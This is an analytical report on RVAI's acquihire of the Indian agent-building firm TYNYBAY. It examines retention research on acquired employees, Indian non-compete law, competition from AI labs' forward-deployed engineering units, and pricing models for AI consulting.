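Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, is one of the best-documented successes, though most of the figures are its own. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, cut the time customers took to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two, and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, and in November 2025 it put the savings at $60 million.

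Klarna's assistant clearly reached production and saved time. The effect on profit is also plausible, because Klarna relied heavily on outside contractors for customer service and could buy fewer hours from them. But Klarna didn't publish a full calculation that included the cost of building and running the assistant. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, which gave up part of the saving.

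In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this before the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant.

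The voice bot was in production and may well have handled thousands of simple calls, but the bank couldn't reduce its wage bill because it still needed the 45 employees. It would probably have discovered this before announcing the job cuts if it had compared total calls and overtime before and after introducing the bot.

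## Do acquired teams stay?

A client that buys an agent will need its builders again when a form or a rule changes and the agent has to be corrected. RVAI now owns TYNYBAY's software, but the engineers who understand it can resign. Even a few departures can undo much of a team's value, because they break up pairs of colleagues who know how to work together. A team of ten has 45 such pairs. If three people leave, 21 remain, so the team loses 30% of its members but 53% of its working relationships. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) cites research in which the loss of one member led to a large and lasting fall in the performance of the rest of the team.

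### Why people leave and what holds them

People who join a start-up take a risk for its mission, its founders and the hope that their shares will be worth something, according to Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025). A sale can change all of this without their consent. Kim, who wrote his study at the Wharton School, thinks this lack of choice is the main difference between acquired employees and ordinary recruits. Founders and early investors usually negotiate a sale in private, and everyone else finds out afterwards. An acquisition can therefore place people in a large company they would never have applied to. One early employee of a start-up told Kim that the buyer's processes and rules "took months to learn", and that large companies care most about avoiding mistakes.

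Money from the sale can also encourage people to leave. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, the Berkeley professor Toby Stuart points out that employees with shares may receive a payout, which makes it easier to take a risky next step. Kim doubts this explains much, because founders usually get most of the gains and he left founders out of his study. It is unknown whether TYNYBAY's ordinary employees held shares.

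Buyers try to keep people by deferring some of their pay, usually by granting shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them over time. Suppose an engineer gets shares worth $40,000 that vest over four years, starting at the end of the first. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing, but if she leaves after twelve, she keeps $10,000 worth. After four years she owns all of them, and the grant no longer gives her a reason to stay. A retention bonus works similarly, but the buyer pays cash on an agreed date to anyone still there. A buyer can also hold back part of the founders' price until they have stayed for an agreed time.

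Kim reports that shares in such deals typically vest over three to four years. Neither RVAI nor TYNYBAY has disclosed any vesting terms. Shares in a four-month-old private company are hard to value or sell, so if RVAI had enough cash, offering it would probably have given the team a stronger reason to stay.

An engineer may also stay because she knows how to work with her colleagues, including who understands an insurer's database and whose code needs a second look. She would have to learn this again elsewhere. If the buyer splits up the team, it weakens this reason to stay.

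### How many leave

Kim's study is the best evidence on ordinary employees. He used US Census Bureau records to follow the staff of 3,700 high-tech start-ups less than ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared about 230,000 acquired employees with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year. The two groups were similar in age, sex and earnings.

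Before this matching, 34% of acquired employees left within the first year, compared with 12% of regular hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives 33% and 12% from an earlier version of the study. The table shows the matched groups. Each figure for acquired employees is the rate for regular hires plus Kim's estimate of the gap.

| Years after the purchase | Regular hires who had left | Acquired employees who had left | Gap in percentage points |
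|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7 |
| 2 | 35.0% | 48.6% | 13.6 |
| 3 | 51.7% | 60.7% | 9.0 |

The gap narrows because the extra departures come early. Of the acquired employees who stayed through the first year, about 42% left over the next two, compared with about 46% of regular hires. People who dislike the new employer seem to find out quickly. If TYNYBAY follows this pattern, the riskiest period ended in autumn 2026.

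The first-year figure may understate the loss, because Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. Roughly another 10% of acquired employees did not work there that long. The records also don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and a buyer may be glad to lose some of the people it acquired. Kim looked for signs of mass dismissals and found none. Acquired employees who left were about as likely to become unemployed as regular hires who left. The gap in departure rates between the two groups was also no larger when the start-up had patents, which a buyer could have kept while dismissing the staff.

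### Differences between the two firms

To test whether a clash between the firms makes people leave, Kim looked at where employees who left each firm before the deal went next. If they tended to join young companies, he treated the firm as more entrepreneurial. He called a deal a mismatch when the start-up scored higher on this measure than its buyer, and 56% of the acquired employees were in such deals.

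In the first year, acquired employees were 25 percentage points more likely to leave than regular hires in mismatched deals, and 17 points more likely in deals without a mismatch. By the third year, the differences were about 12 and 4 points, and the 4-point difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mismatch made almost no difference to whether regular hires left, which supports Kim's argument about choice, since they knew what they were joining. But most of the early departures would apparently have happened even in a well-matched deal.

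Kim's typical buyer was 23 years old and had 1,900 employees, while RVAI was four months old. TYNYBAY, with 10 to 49 employees and about five years in business, was closer to the study's typical start-up, which had 42 employees and was four years old. RVAI had hardly had time to build a bureaucracy, so an engineer who disliked large companies had less reason to leave. But RVAI's founders came from staffing and finance, and engineers who had set their own pace might dislike working to a consultant's sales promises. Employees may also worry that a young buyer won't be able to pay them next year.

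RVAI probably lacked experience too, as there is no report that it had bought a company before TYNYBAY. Kim found that about 60% of acquired staff normally left within three years of a mismatched deal. Among companies that bought several start-ups, departures from such deals were 0.9 percentage points lower for each earlier purchase. At that rate, the extra turnover from a mismatch would disappear after about four purchases. Experienced buyers were no better at picking start-ups that suited them, so they seem to have learned how to treat people after the deal.

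The version Kim published four years later, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), is more encouraging for RVAI. The gap between acquired employees and regular hires was smaller for people who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders remained, and for start-ups that the buyer kept as separate units. RVAI runs its agent business as a division under the TYNYBAY name, with two of the founders in charge. Keeping the founders and a separate unit could be signs of a good deal as well as reasons employees stay, since a buyer is more likely to leave a team alone when it is working well.

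There is stronger evidence that founders themselves affect whether employees stay. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census working paper, looked at start-ups whose founders had died prematurely, because such a death is unlikely to result from the firm's own troubles. Employee turnover rose significantly after founders departed, especially in older and larger start-ups and among people who had worked with the founder for a long time. TYNYBAY is small, so the effect might be modest. But the employees who have worked with Gopu the longest might be the most likely to leave if he does, and they probably know the most about the firm's software.

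### The most valuable people

Kim expected high earners to leave most readily, because they have the best offers elsewhere. He concludes that they did, but his estimates show only that high pay did less to keep acquired employees than regular hires. By the second year, regular hires in the top quarter of the buyer's pay range were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have left than other regular hires. Acquired employees in that quarter were only 2 points less likely to have left than other acquired employees. This difference between the two groups didn't appear in the first year, perhaps because people were waiting for their first shares to vest.

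*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found that employees who joined a company through an acquisition left at a much higher rate than those it hired directly. The study used more than 30 million résumés to examine two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies, and compared each acquired employee with a similar person the same buyer had hired directly that year. The gap was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were most common in executive, technical, business development and sales roles, which include those of Gopu, a technical executive, and Dawson, who runs sales.

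Both studies cover technology companies bought for many reasons. Stuart told Analysis Group that deals made only for the staff are small and uncommon, and buyers in such deals may try harder to keep people. *Skill-biased acquisitions?*, Xiao and Lindholm Dahlstrand's study of small technology firms, found that turnover after a purchase depended heavily on whether the buyer wanted to retain the employees. RVAI presumably wanted to retain TYNYBAY's, since it called the deal an "acquihire" and gave two founders senior jobs.

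Founders differ from other employees because they usually negotiate the sale and so choose their new employer. In *Does acqui-hiring pay off?*, Seitz and Lehmann followed 454 founders who joined Google or Meta through 241 deals. Individual founders were harder to keep than whole teams of co-founders. Preserving the co-founders' relative rank was also important, since a founder who ran the company may not like reporting to someone they once managed.

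RVAI seems to have handled rank well by putting TYNYBAY's former chief executive, Gopu, in charge of the division. TYNYBAY had four co-founders, and it is less clear whether RVAI kept them all. Google and Meta are also very different employers from RVAI, because they can offer a founder far more money but he would be one of many managers there, whereas Gopu runs a large part of RVAI's business.

### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

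A buyer may want a team it has little use for. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, call this talent hoarding and use a simple model to show how it can happen. Two rival companies sell in one market and a start-up operates in an unrelated one, so the start-up doesn't threaten either company as a competitor. Each company knows whether the team would suit it well or badly, but not whether the team would suit its rival. One company can make an offer first. If the founder refuses, the other can make one.

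Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 and a start-up earns 10. The start-up's team is a bad fit for the first company and would raise its earnings only to 105. After paying 10 for the start-up, the first company would have 95, or 5 less than if it bought nothing and nothing else changed. But if the team is a good fit for the rival and the rival buys it, the first company's earnings will fall to 80. If the chance of that is 50%, the first company would earn 90 on average by waiting. It therefore buys a team it can't use well, and would do so whenever the chance of a good fit at the rival was above 25%.

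Hoarding can also hurt employees. When Benkert and colleagues added a possible recession to the model, hoarding always led to more hiring, but it could also lead to more lay-offs if recessions were likely enough or tended to hit both companies together. A company that bought a team mainly to keep it from a rival has little reason to keep paying it when money is short.

The model fits small targets better than it fits small buyers such as RVAI. Benkert and colleagues cite a US government review of purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019, in which more than half the targets had fewer than ten employees. Those buyers could afford to pay people they barely needed, but RVAI almost certainly couldn't, and it had an obvious use for the team. Hiring a few dozen engineers in Hyderabad would also hardly have weakened its competitors. It is much more plausible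 that RVAI was buying a skill it lacked, which is the motive Gala and Mueller describe.

RVAI is more likely to lose engineers to hoarding than to hoard them itself. A larger company that wanted agent builders, or wanted to keep them from a competitor, could make the engineers an offer. Benkert and colleagues note that a company can own and license a technology but can't own the people it hires. RVAI could therefore stop a competitor from copying TYNYBAY's software, but not from recruiting the engineers who wrote it.

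### What Indian law allows

RVAI can't rely on contracts to stop an engineer from joining a competitor. Section 27 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 voids an agreement to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Indian courts apply this even to reasonable non-compete clauses if they continue after a job ends, according to Chambers and Partners' *Employment 2025* (2025).

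A Delhi High Court case from mid-2025 is close to TYNYBAY's situation. Nishith Desai Associates' *Beyond Reasonableness* describes how Varun Tyagi, a software engineer at Daffodil Software, worked on a child-nutrition system for a government client, Digital India Corporation. He resigned, served three months' notice and joined the client the next day. His contract barred him from working for Daffodil's clients for three years, and a lower court ordered him not to take the job. The High Court overturned the order. According to Bar and Bench's *Employee can't be forced to either return to ex-employer or remain idle*, the judge held that an employee can't be made to "either work for the previous employer or remain idle".

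*Delhi HC Declares Post-Employment Non-Compete Clauses Void Under Section 27* (Sharma, 2025) calls the judgment a landmark, though it mostly applied older rulings of India's Supreme Court. That makes it more useful as a guide to Hyderabad, where courts must follow the Supreme Court but not the Delhi High Court. An insurer could probably hire the engineer who built its agent, and so could one of the Global Capability Centres that RVAI helps set up.

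RVAI has some protection. DLA Piper's *Enforcement of post-termination restrictive covenants in employment contracts* explains that Indian courts generally uphold non-compete and confidentiality duties during employment, including the notice period. Chambers and Partners adds that some courts have also accepted restrictions that apply after the job ends, if they protect trade secrets or business connections. Daffodil had a weak claim to such protection because its client owned all the code. RVAI's claim would be stronger for products that TYNYBAY owned than for anything a bank had paid TYNYBAY to build and then owned.

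Founders can face tighter limits than employees. Under an exception in Section 27, someone who sells the goodwill of a business (its reputation and customer relationships) can agree not to run a similar business within reasonable local limits. This could matter to RVAI, since an agent-building firm costs little to start. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired employees founded companies, possibly because new owners neglected the employees' ideas. A valid agreement could stop Gopu from opening a competitor to TYNYBAY in Hyderabad, but it couldn't make him stay at RVAI, and it wouldn't bind engineers who sold no part of the business.

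The rules on transferring staff depend on how RVAI structured the purchase. If it bought TYNYBAY's shares, the engineers kept the same legal employer and didn't have to consent. If it bought only the business, their contracts wouldn't have passed to RVAI automatically, and each engineer could have refused to move. The labour law in force at the time also entitled "workmen" to notice and compensation when a business was transferred, unless the new employer offered terms at least as good and counted their earlier years of service. Managers don't count as workmen, and whether software engineers do has been disputed.

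Buying only the business might have been better for retention. Anyone who strongly disliked RVAI could have refused to join at the start, and those who accepted would have made a choice similar to that of Kim's regular hires. Rediff's report that the whole staff would move repeated an announcement from the day of the deal, when nobody could know how many would stay.

Because the law does little to stop engineers from leaving, RVAI has to keep them through pay, interesting work and good management. Under the same law, other companies in Hyderabad can't stop their engineers from joining RVAI, which makes replacements easier to find. RVAI was founded by a recruiter, which may help it hire them, but they would still have to learn how TYNYBAY's agents and clients work.

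### The founders since the deal

There is little public evidence on whether TYNYBAY's staff stayed. In January 2026, four months after the purchase, TYNYBAY's leadership page listed Gopu, as chief AI officer, and Dawson among RVAI's executives. In August 2026, Gopu's OpenUK profile still listed him as chief AI officer, but at TYNYBAY rather than RVAI. The profile is undated and such pages are often out of date, so it is only weak evidence that he stayed for eleven months. There is no similar evidence for Dawson after January.

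The leadership page doesn't mention the other two co-founders, Anumula and Schubert, or the two founding members whom Gopu named in the press release. But they may still work at RVAI in less senior jobs, since the page lists only four people, two of whom are RVAI's own founders. Or they may have left TYNYBAY before the sale, since a co-founder can keep the title and some shares long after leaving.

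RVAI apparently hadn't imposed new habits on the team by January. On the same page, TYNYBAY still advertised remote work, flexible hours and regular team retreats, and called its employees "TYNYpreneurs". Keeping these customs should reduce the kind of mismatch that Kim measured. But remote work also makes it easier to leave, because an engineer who can work from anywhere can take a job with a company in Bengaluru or abroad without moving.

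No figures are available for the rest of the staff. If TYNYBAY had 30 employees, near the middle of Clutch's range, Kim's matched rates would mean about ten departures in the first year, compared with about three if RVAI had hired the same people directly. A prospective client could ask RVAI how many of the engineers who joined in September 2025 are still there, and whether they include the people who built the agents RVAI is offering the client.

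## Can a small services firm compete with AI labs and integrators?

When RVAI bought TYNYBAY in September 2025, consultants, integrators and small specialists did much of the work of fitting agents into clients' businesses. In 2026, the companies that make language models began selling this service themselves. They send forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation and build agents around its data and software. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), this copies a long-standing practice of the data-analysis company Palantir.

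### Labs and cloud companies

| Business | Announced | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | May 2026 | over $4 billion | hundreds of engineers |
| Ode with Anthropic | May 2026 | about $1.5 billion | engineers from two acquired firms and Anthropic |
| Amazon's forward-deployed engineering unit | June 2026 | $1 billion | five or six teams planned at first |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | mid-2026 | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

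OpenAI controls its Deployment Company but shares ownership with investment firms and consultancies, including McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini (OpenAI, 2026). The company started by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and other specialists. The Deployment Company's projects begin with a study of where AI could help most and then focus on a few processes, much as TYNYBAY's do. Gopu gives a price of $200,000 for his bank client's project. At that price, $4 billion would pay for 20,000 projects.

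The investors' contacts may matter as much as their money. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, any of which could become a client. Google Cloud also reached an agreement with the private equity firm CVC in April 2026. RVAI has only its founders' contacts and whatever clients TYNYBAY brought.

Anthropic founded Ode with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in about $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). Fortune (2026) saw the venture as direct competition for the world's largest consulting firms. But Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the venture is meant for mid-sized companies, such as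 community banks and regional health systems, that can't build AI systems alone. A small agent builder would hope to win the same clients.

Amazon's engineers threaten TYNYBAY's claim of speed. Bensinger reports for Reuters that they will stay with a customer for 45 days, which falls within TYNYBAY's promised 4 to 8 weeks. Amazon also promises that customers will be able to manage on their own afterwards. If clients come to expect this, a firm like TYNYBAY will find it harder to charge for monitoring and upkeep.

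Microsoft's 6,000-person Frontier Company is probably less of a change than it appears. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that it looks like a makeover of existing consulting teams, and that the $2.5 billion may include money Microsoft had already committed to them.

Direct help from the model's maker doesn't guarantee a good agent either. BBVA, a Spanish bank, had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the project. The engineer proposed having some agents check others' output, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The figures come from 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has a reason to praise the result. Even so, 80% is far below the 99.9% that TYNYBAY advertises for its banking agents, one of which also analyses credit.

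### The integrators

Large services firms have responded by working with the labs and buying skills. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network, and *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) describes an alliance that places OpenAI-trained engineers in IBM's consulting business. The labs therefore compete with integrators for some clients and rely on them to reach others.

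These companies can spend far more on acquisitions than RVAI can. In July 2025 Capgemini agreed to pay $3.3 billion for WNS, an outsourcing company that runs processes such as insurance claims for its clients, and said the deal would make it a leader in operations run with AI agents. In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI firm with about 400 employees. Accenture didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it above $1 billion. The software company ServiceNow paid $2.85 billion for the agent maker Moveworks, a purchase Analysys Mason lists among the deals of early 2025.

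Buying WNS gave Capgemini thousands of people who already knew how clients' claims and accounts departments worked, along with contracts to run those departments. Faculty is more like TYNYBAY, since it consists mainly of specialists. A small team can compete with a large one if agents succeed mostly because of good engineering, but if they succeed because the builder already runs the client's process, Capgemini has an advantage that RVAI can't gain by hiring.

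### What a small firm can offer and what it lacks

A small firm's clearest advantage is price. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) describes a project costing a few million dollars, in which Ode built an agent for LogicGate, a maker of risk-management software. The agent cut the time LogicGate needs to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, so the details need some caution, but if the price is accurate, it is at least ten times what Gopu's bank paid. It is also far more than the whole AI budget of the median larger company in Baslandze and colleagues' survey. Many companies that a private equity firm would call "mid-sized" could afford TYNYBAY but not Ode.

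A small firm can also give such clients more attention. After buying Northslope, OpenAI's Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients and planned to favour companies OpenAI had long worked with. An Indian insurer with no such history might wait a long time for an engineer. At RVAI, it could be one of the most important accounts and would probably deal with Gopu himself.

Freedom to choose among models is another argument for an independent builder, though a weaker one than it used to be. OpenAI's engineers connect clients to OpenAI's models, and Ode builds on Anthropic's Claude, even where a cheaper model would do. An independent firm could use an inexpensive model to sort documents and a stronger one to judge a difficult claim. But clients can now get that choice from Microsoft, which offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including open-source ones. Microsoft still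 has an interest in keeping clients on its own platform, so TYNYBAY would be the more neutral adviser if it uses several suppliers' models.

Dependence on those suppliers is a weakness. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic replaced fixed subscriptions, at $40 or $200 per user a month, with an access fee plus a separate charge for usage. Fixed subscriptions no longer worked because agents used far more than a person could. Developers often pay by usage already, so this change may not have affected RVAI. But a firm that promises a client a fixed price for two years takes a risk if its supplier can change terms during that time, and a few dozen engineers in Hyderabad have little power to negotiate. They also can't see new models early, whereas OpenAI says its deployment engineers can build for upcoming capabilities.

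### What buyers' advisers ask for

To enter HFS Research's 2026 study, a supplier must present three large cases in production, at least two of them "customer-facing". It can add a pilot only if the client will vouch for it, and can use an internal project only if it lacks enough external ones. Evidence of results for clients counts for 40% of the assessment, twice as much as the supplier's technology and methods.

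TYNYBAY's published record wouldn't meet these conditions. Gopu describes two clients, one short of the minimum, and names neither. The improvements he reports are well above the productivity gain that HFS Research asks for, but nobody can call the clients to check. HFS Research doesn't define "customer-facing". Its rule about a supplier's own offices suggests that the term means any work for an outside client, in which case both of Gopu's examples could count. If the term covers only agents that deal with a client's own customers, both fail, because one reads claims documents and the other handles a bank's internal loan work. TYNYBAY may have better cases that it shows to prospective clients in private.

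Most small firms would struggle with these conditions, which suit suppliers to very large companies. Of the 36 suppliers it assessed, HFS Research singled out Accenture, Cognizant, IBM, Infosys and Wipro. A regional insurer choosing a firm to read its loss records might need only one reference from a similar insurer, and getting that reference would probably help RVAI more than publishing another product page.

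Even large suppliers have less proof than their size suggests. HFS Research found that most reuse a few cases across clients and industries, and that their technology partners think the suppliers often overstate the value they deliver. Agents worked about 70% autonomously only in narrow fields such as software testing, IT support and customer service. The 42 clients HFS consulted gave their suppliers an average of 8.5 out of 10, but suppliers probably don't offer unhappy clients as references. A small firm with three well-documented cases in claims processing could therefore have stronger evidence in that field than a much larger competitor.

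### Selling people and selling agents

RVAI earns money by finding staff for clients and by building agents that reduce the need for staff. The same project can benefit both businesses, but they can also give RVAI conflicting incentives when it advises clients.

Suppose RVAI supplies 20 contract clerks to an insurer and keeps $200 a month for each, or $48,000 a year. TYNYBAY could build an agent to automate most of their work for $200,000, of which $50,000 would be profit. RVAI would earn slightly more from the agent than from the clerks in the first year, but if the insurer would otherwise have kept the clerks for three years, they would bring in $144,000. If RVAI only recruits permanent staff for a single fee, it would gain by selling the agent, because it has already been paid for the clerks and the agent is new business. RVAI hasn't published how it charges, but a client could ask what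 the firm would earn from each option before taking its advice.

The conflict is smaller if RVAI mainly recruits AI engineers, as its "AI talent solutions" suggest. But TYNYBAY could then lose work, because a client with good engineers of its own can build the next agent without help.

Both halves of RVAI could find customers among India's Global Capability Centres. HFS Research's *Build your enterprise AI engine with growing Indian GCC talent* cites estimates from Nasscom, the Indian technology trade body, that the country had 2,117 centres with 2.36 million employees in the year to March 2026. Five years earlier it had 1,600 centres and 1.7 million employees. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov put the centres' revenue at $64.6 billion for the year to March 2024. Most of that revenue comes from the parent companies, so it is closer to a budget than to sales.

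Growth in the number of centres helps the recruitment business most directly, since each new one has to hire its first staff. Companies with $500 million to $5 billion in revenue opened 28 of the 93 new centres that HFS Research counted for 2024, and 49 of the 105 for 2025. This shift also suits RVAI, because a mid-sized company opening its first office in India is more likely to need outside help than a large one that already has several.

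More than 250,000 AI and machine-learning specialists work in the centres, about one employee in ten, and access to specialised talent has overtaken cost as companies' main reason for coming to India. This demand helps a recruiter but makes it harder for a firm to keep its own engineers, especially in Hyderabad, where the number of new centres rose by 75% in 2025 while Bengaluru's fell by 16%. HFS Research also advises companies to employ their AI specialists directly, because they can't keep long-term control of their skills and intellectual property with contractors. A company that followed this advice would hire through RVAI and then have less use for TYNYBAY.

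HFS Research reports rising wages and staff turnover, which help the agent business by making automation more valuable. Slower hiring would also help if the centres used agents to handle more work with the same number of people, but these figures show no clear sign of that. Average staff per centre rose slightly over the five years, from about 1,060 to 1,115. However, the figures end in March 2026, and the count of new centres doesn't include how many people each one hired. HFS Research also sells data and advice about the centres, which gives it a reason to stress their growth. It reports slower revenue growth in 2025 at India's largest IT services firms, which could push them to pursue the smaller contracts that TYNYBAY needs.

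### Who keeps the gain

How a supplier charges determines who benefits when AI makes its engineers faster and who loses when an agent performs poorly. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a client $100,000 in its first year. Building it used to take 1,000 hours, but AI coding tools have cut this to 500. The supplier's costs are $25 an hour, and its hourly rate is $40.

| Contract | Client pays | Client's net gain | Supplier's profit |
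|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, before the tools | $40,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| By the hour, with the tools | $20,000 | $80,000 | $7,500 |
| Fixed price, with the tools | $40,000 | $60,000 | $27,500 |
| 40% of the saving, with the tools | $40,000 | $60,000 | $27,500 |

Under an hourly contract, the client gets the whole benefit of faster engineering and the supplier's profit halves, so the supplier has little reason to work faster or to tell the client that it has. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps the benefit until a competitor offers to do the job for $30,000.

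The last two contracts look identical in the table because the figures are for an agent that works as planned. If the agent saves nothing, the client loses $40,000 under the fixed-price contract and the supplier still makes $27,500. Under the results-based contract, the client pays nothing and the supplier loses $12,500, but if the agent saves $200,000, the supplier collects $80,000.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use economic theory to work out when each contract makes sense. A client can't see how hard a consultant works, so it has to base payment on signals such as hours or results, and it should rely more on the signal with less noise:

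weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the result signal

Noise here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the cost signal has four times the variance of the result signal, payment should depend four times as strongly on results. AI strengthens the case for paying for results in two ways. AI tools make hours a worse signal, because the same agent might take 1,000 hours or 500, and an agent's record of everything it does makes its results easier to measure.

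Even when a result is measured accurately, its cause may be unclear. If an insurer introduces a simpler claim form in the same month as the agent, its costs will fall, but it can't tell from even perfect records how much each one saved. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that in such cases the best permanent arrangement is a combination of fixed and variable payment. In the example, the client might pay $20,000 plus 20% of the saving. The supplier would still earn $27,500 if the agent worked as planned, and $7,500 if it saved nothing. The paper is a theoretical argument with examples from large firms, and doesn't test whether clients who follow it do better. Accenture has funded Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford but had no say over the paper.

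The variable part also has to be tied to the right result. Bain & Company distinguishes an output, such as an updated record, from an outcome, such as a completed process. If a client paid TYNYBAY for every invoice its agent handled on its own, TYNYBAY could earn more by loosening the checks that send doubtful invoices to a clerk. Paying for each invoice that proved correct at the end of the month would remove that incentive.

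Suppliers talk about results more than they charge for them. McKinsey gets about a quarter of its fees from contracts based on results, according to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos. Constellation Research reports in *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) that Amazon will charge fixed prices based on outcomes, but this could mean little more than a fixed price for an agreed piece of work. At Ode, under 10% of clients pay a performance bonus, although the company wants more to do so.

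RVAI is badly placed to take this kind of risk. A business with billions of dollars can lose money on some projects and make it back on others, but a small firm with a few large contracts could run short of money for wages if one client disputed the saving. A mixed contract with a fixed fee that covers its costs would suit RVAI better.

Most of Ode's clients own the software Ode builds for them and may resell it, as LogicGate is doing with its agent. If buyers come to expect this, TYNYBAY will have to hand over work it might otherwise reuse for the next client, and RVAI will depend even more on keeping its engineers.

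### Room for many firms, or for a few

Suppliers say the market has more work than they can handle. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says demand for Claude is "significantly outpacing any single delivery model", and an Amazon executive told Bensinger of "a ton of demand". Both have services to sell, but their ventures do seem short of people. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that labs and private equity firms are still working out how to hire enough engineers, and Ode serves only several dozen companies.

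Much of the work is also slow and specific to each client. HFS Research surveyed 550 people at very large companies, and 61% named access to good data as one of the biggest obstacles to using generative AI, while 39% named connecting it to other systems. A better model helps with these problems, but an engineer still needs permission to use a bank's customer database. As long as the work needs people on site, the biggest suppliers can't do all of it, and they have little reason to take on a $200,000 project.

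On a pessimistic reading, small firms will fill the gap only until someone buys or undercuts them. Between May and August 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures bought or agreed to buy four: Tomoro, Northslope, Fractional AI and Casper Studios. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) describes the Casper deal as a way to improve Ode's ability to connect Claude to the systems clients already use, which is the ordinary integration work that a firm like TYNYBAY depends on.

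An acquisition can be a success for a small firm's owners. Hellman & Friedman (2026) reports that Fractional AI's co-founders now run Ode as chief executive and chief technology officer, two years after they started their firm. Such acquisitions are also evidence that small teams have skills the labs want and can't hire quickly enough. But firms that lose their clients and close get no press release, so a list of acquisitions makes small firms' prospects look better than they are.

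The optimists are probably right about the next year or two, at least for projects too small to interest the labs' ventures. After that, the outlook is worse for a firm that offers the same speed and savings as everyone else. RVAI's best protection would be to specialize in a narrow field, such as loss records for mid-sized insurers, where it had more finished projects than its competitors and clients willing to vouch for its work. RVAI might also be acquired, which could reward its founders but would give TYNYBAY's engineers their second new owner in a few years and another reason to consider leaving.
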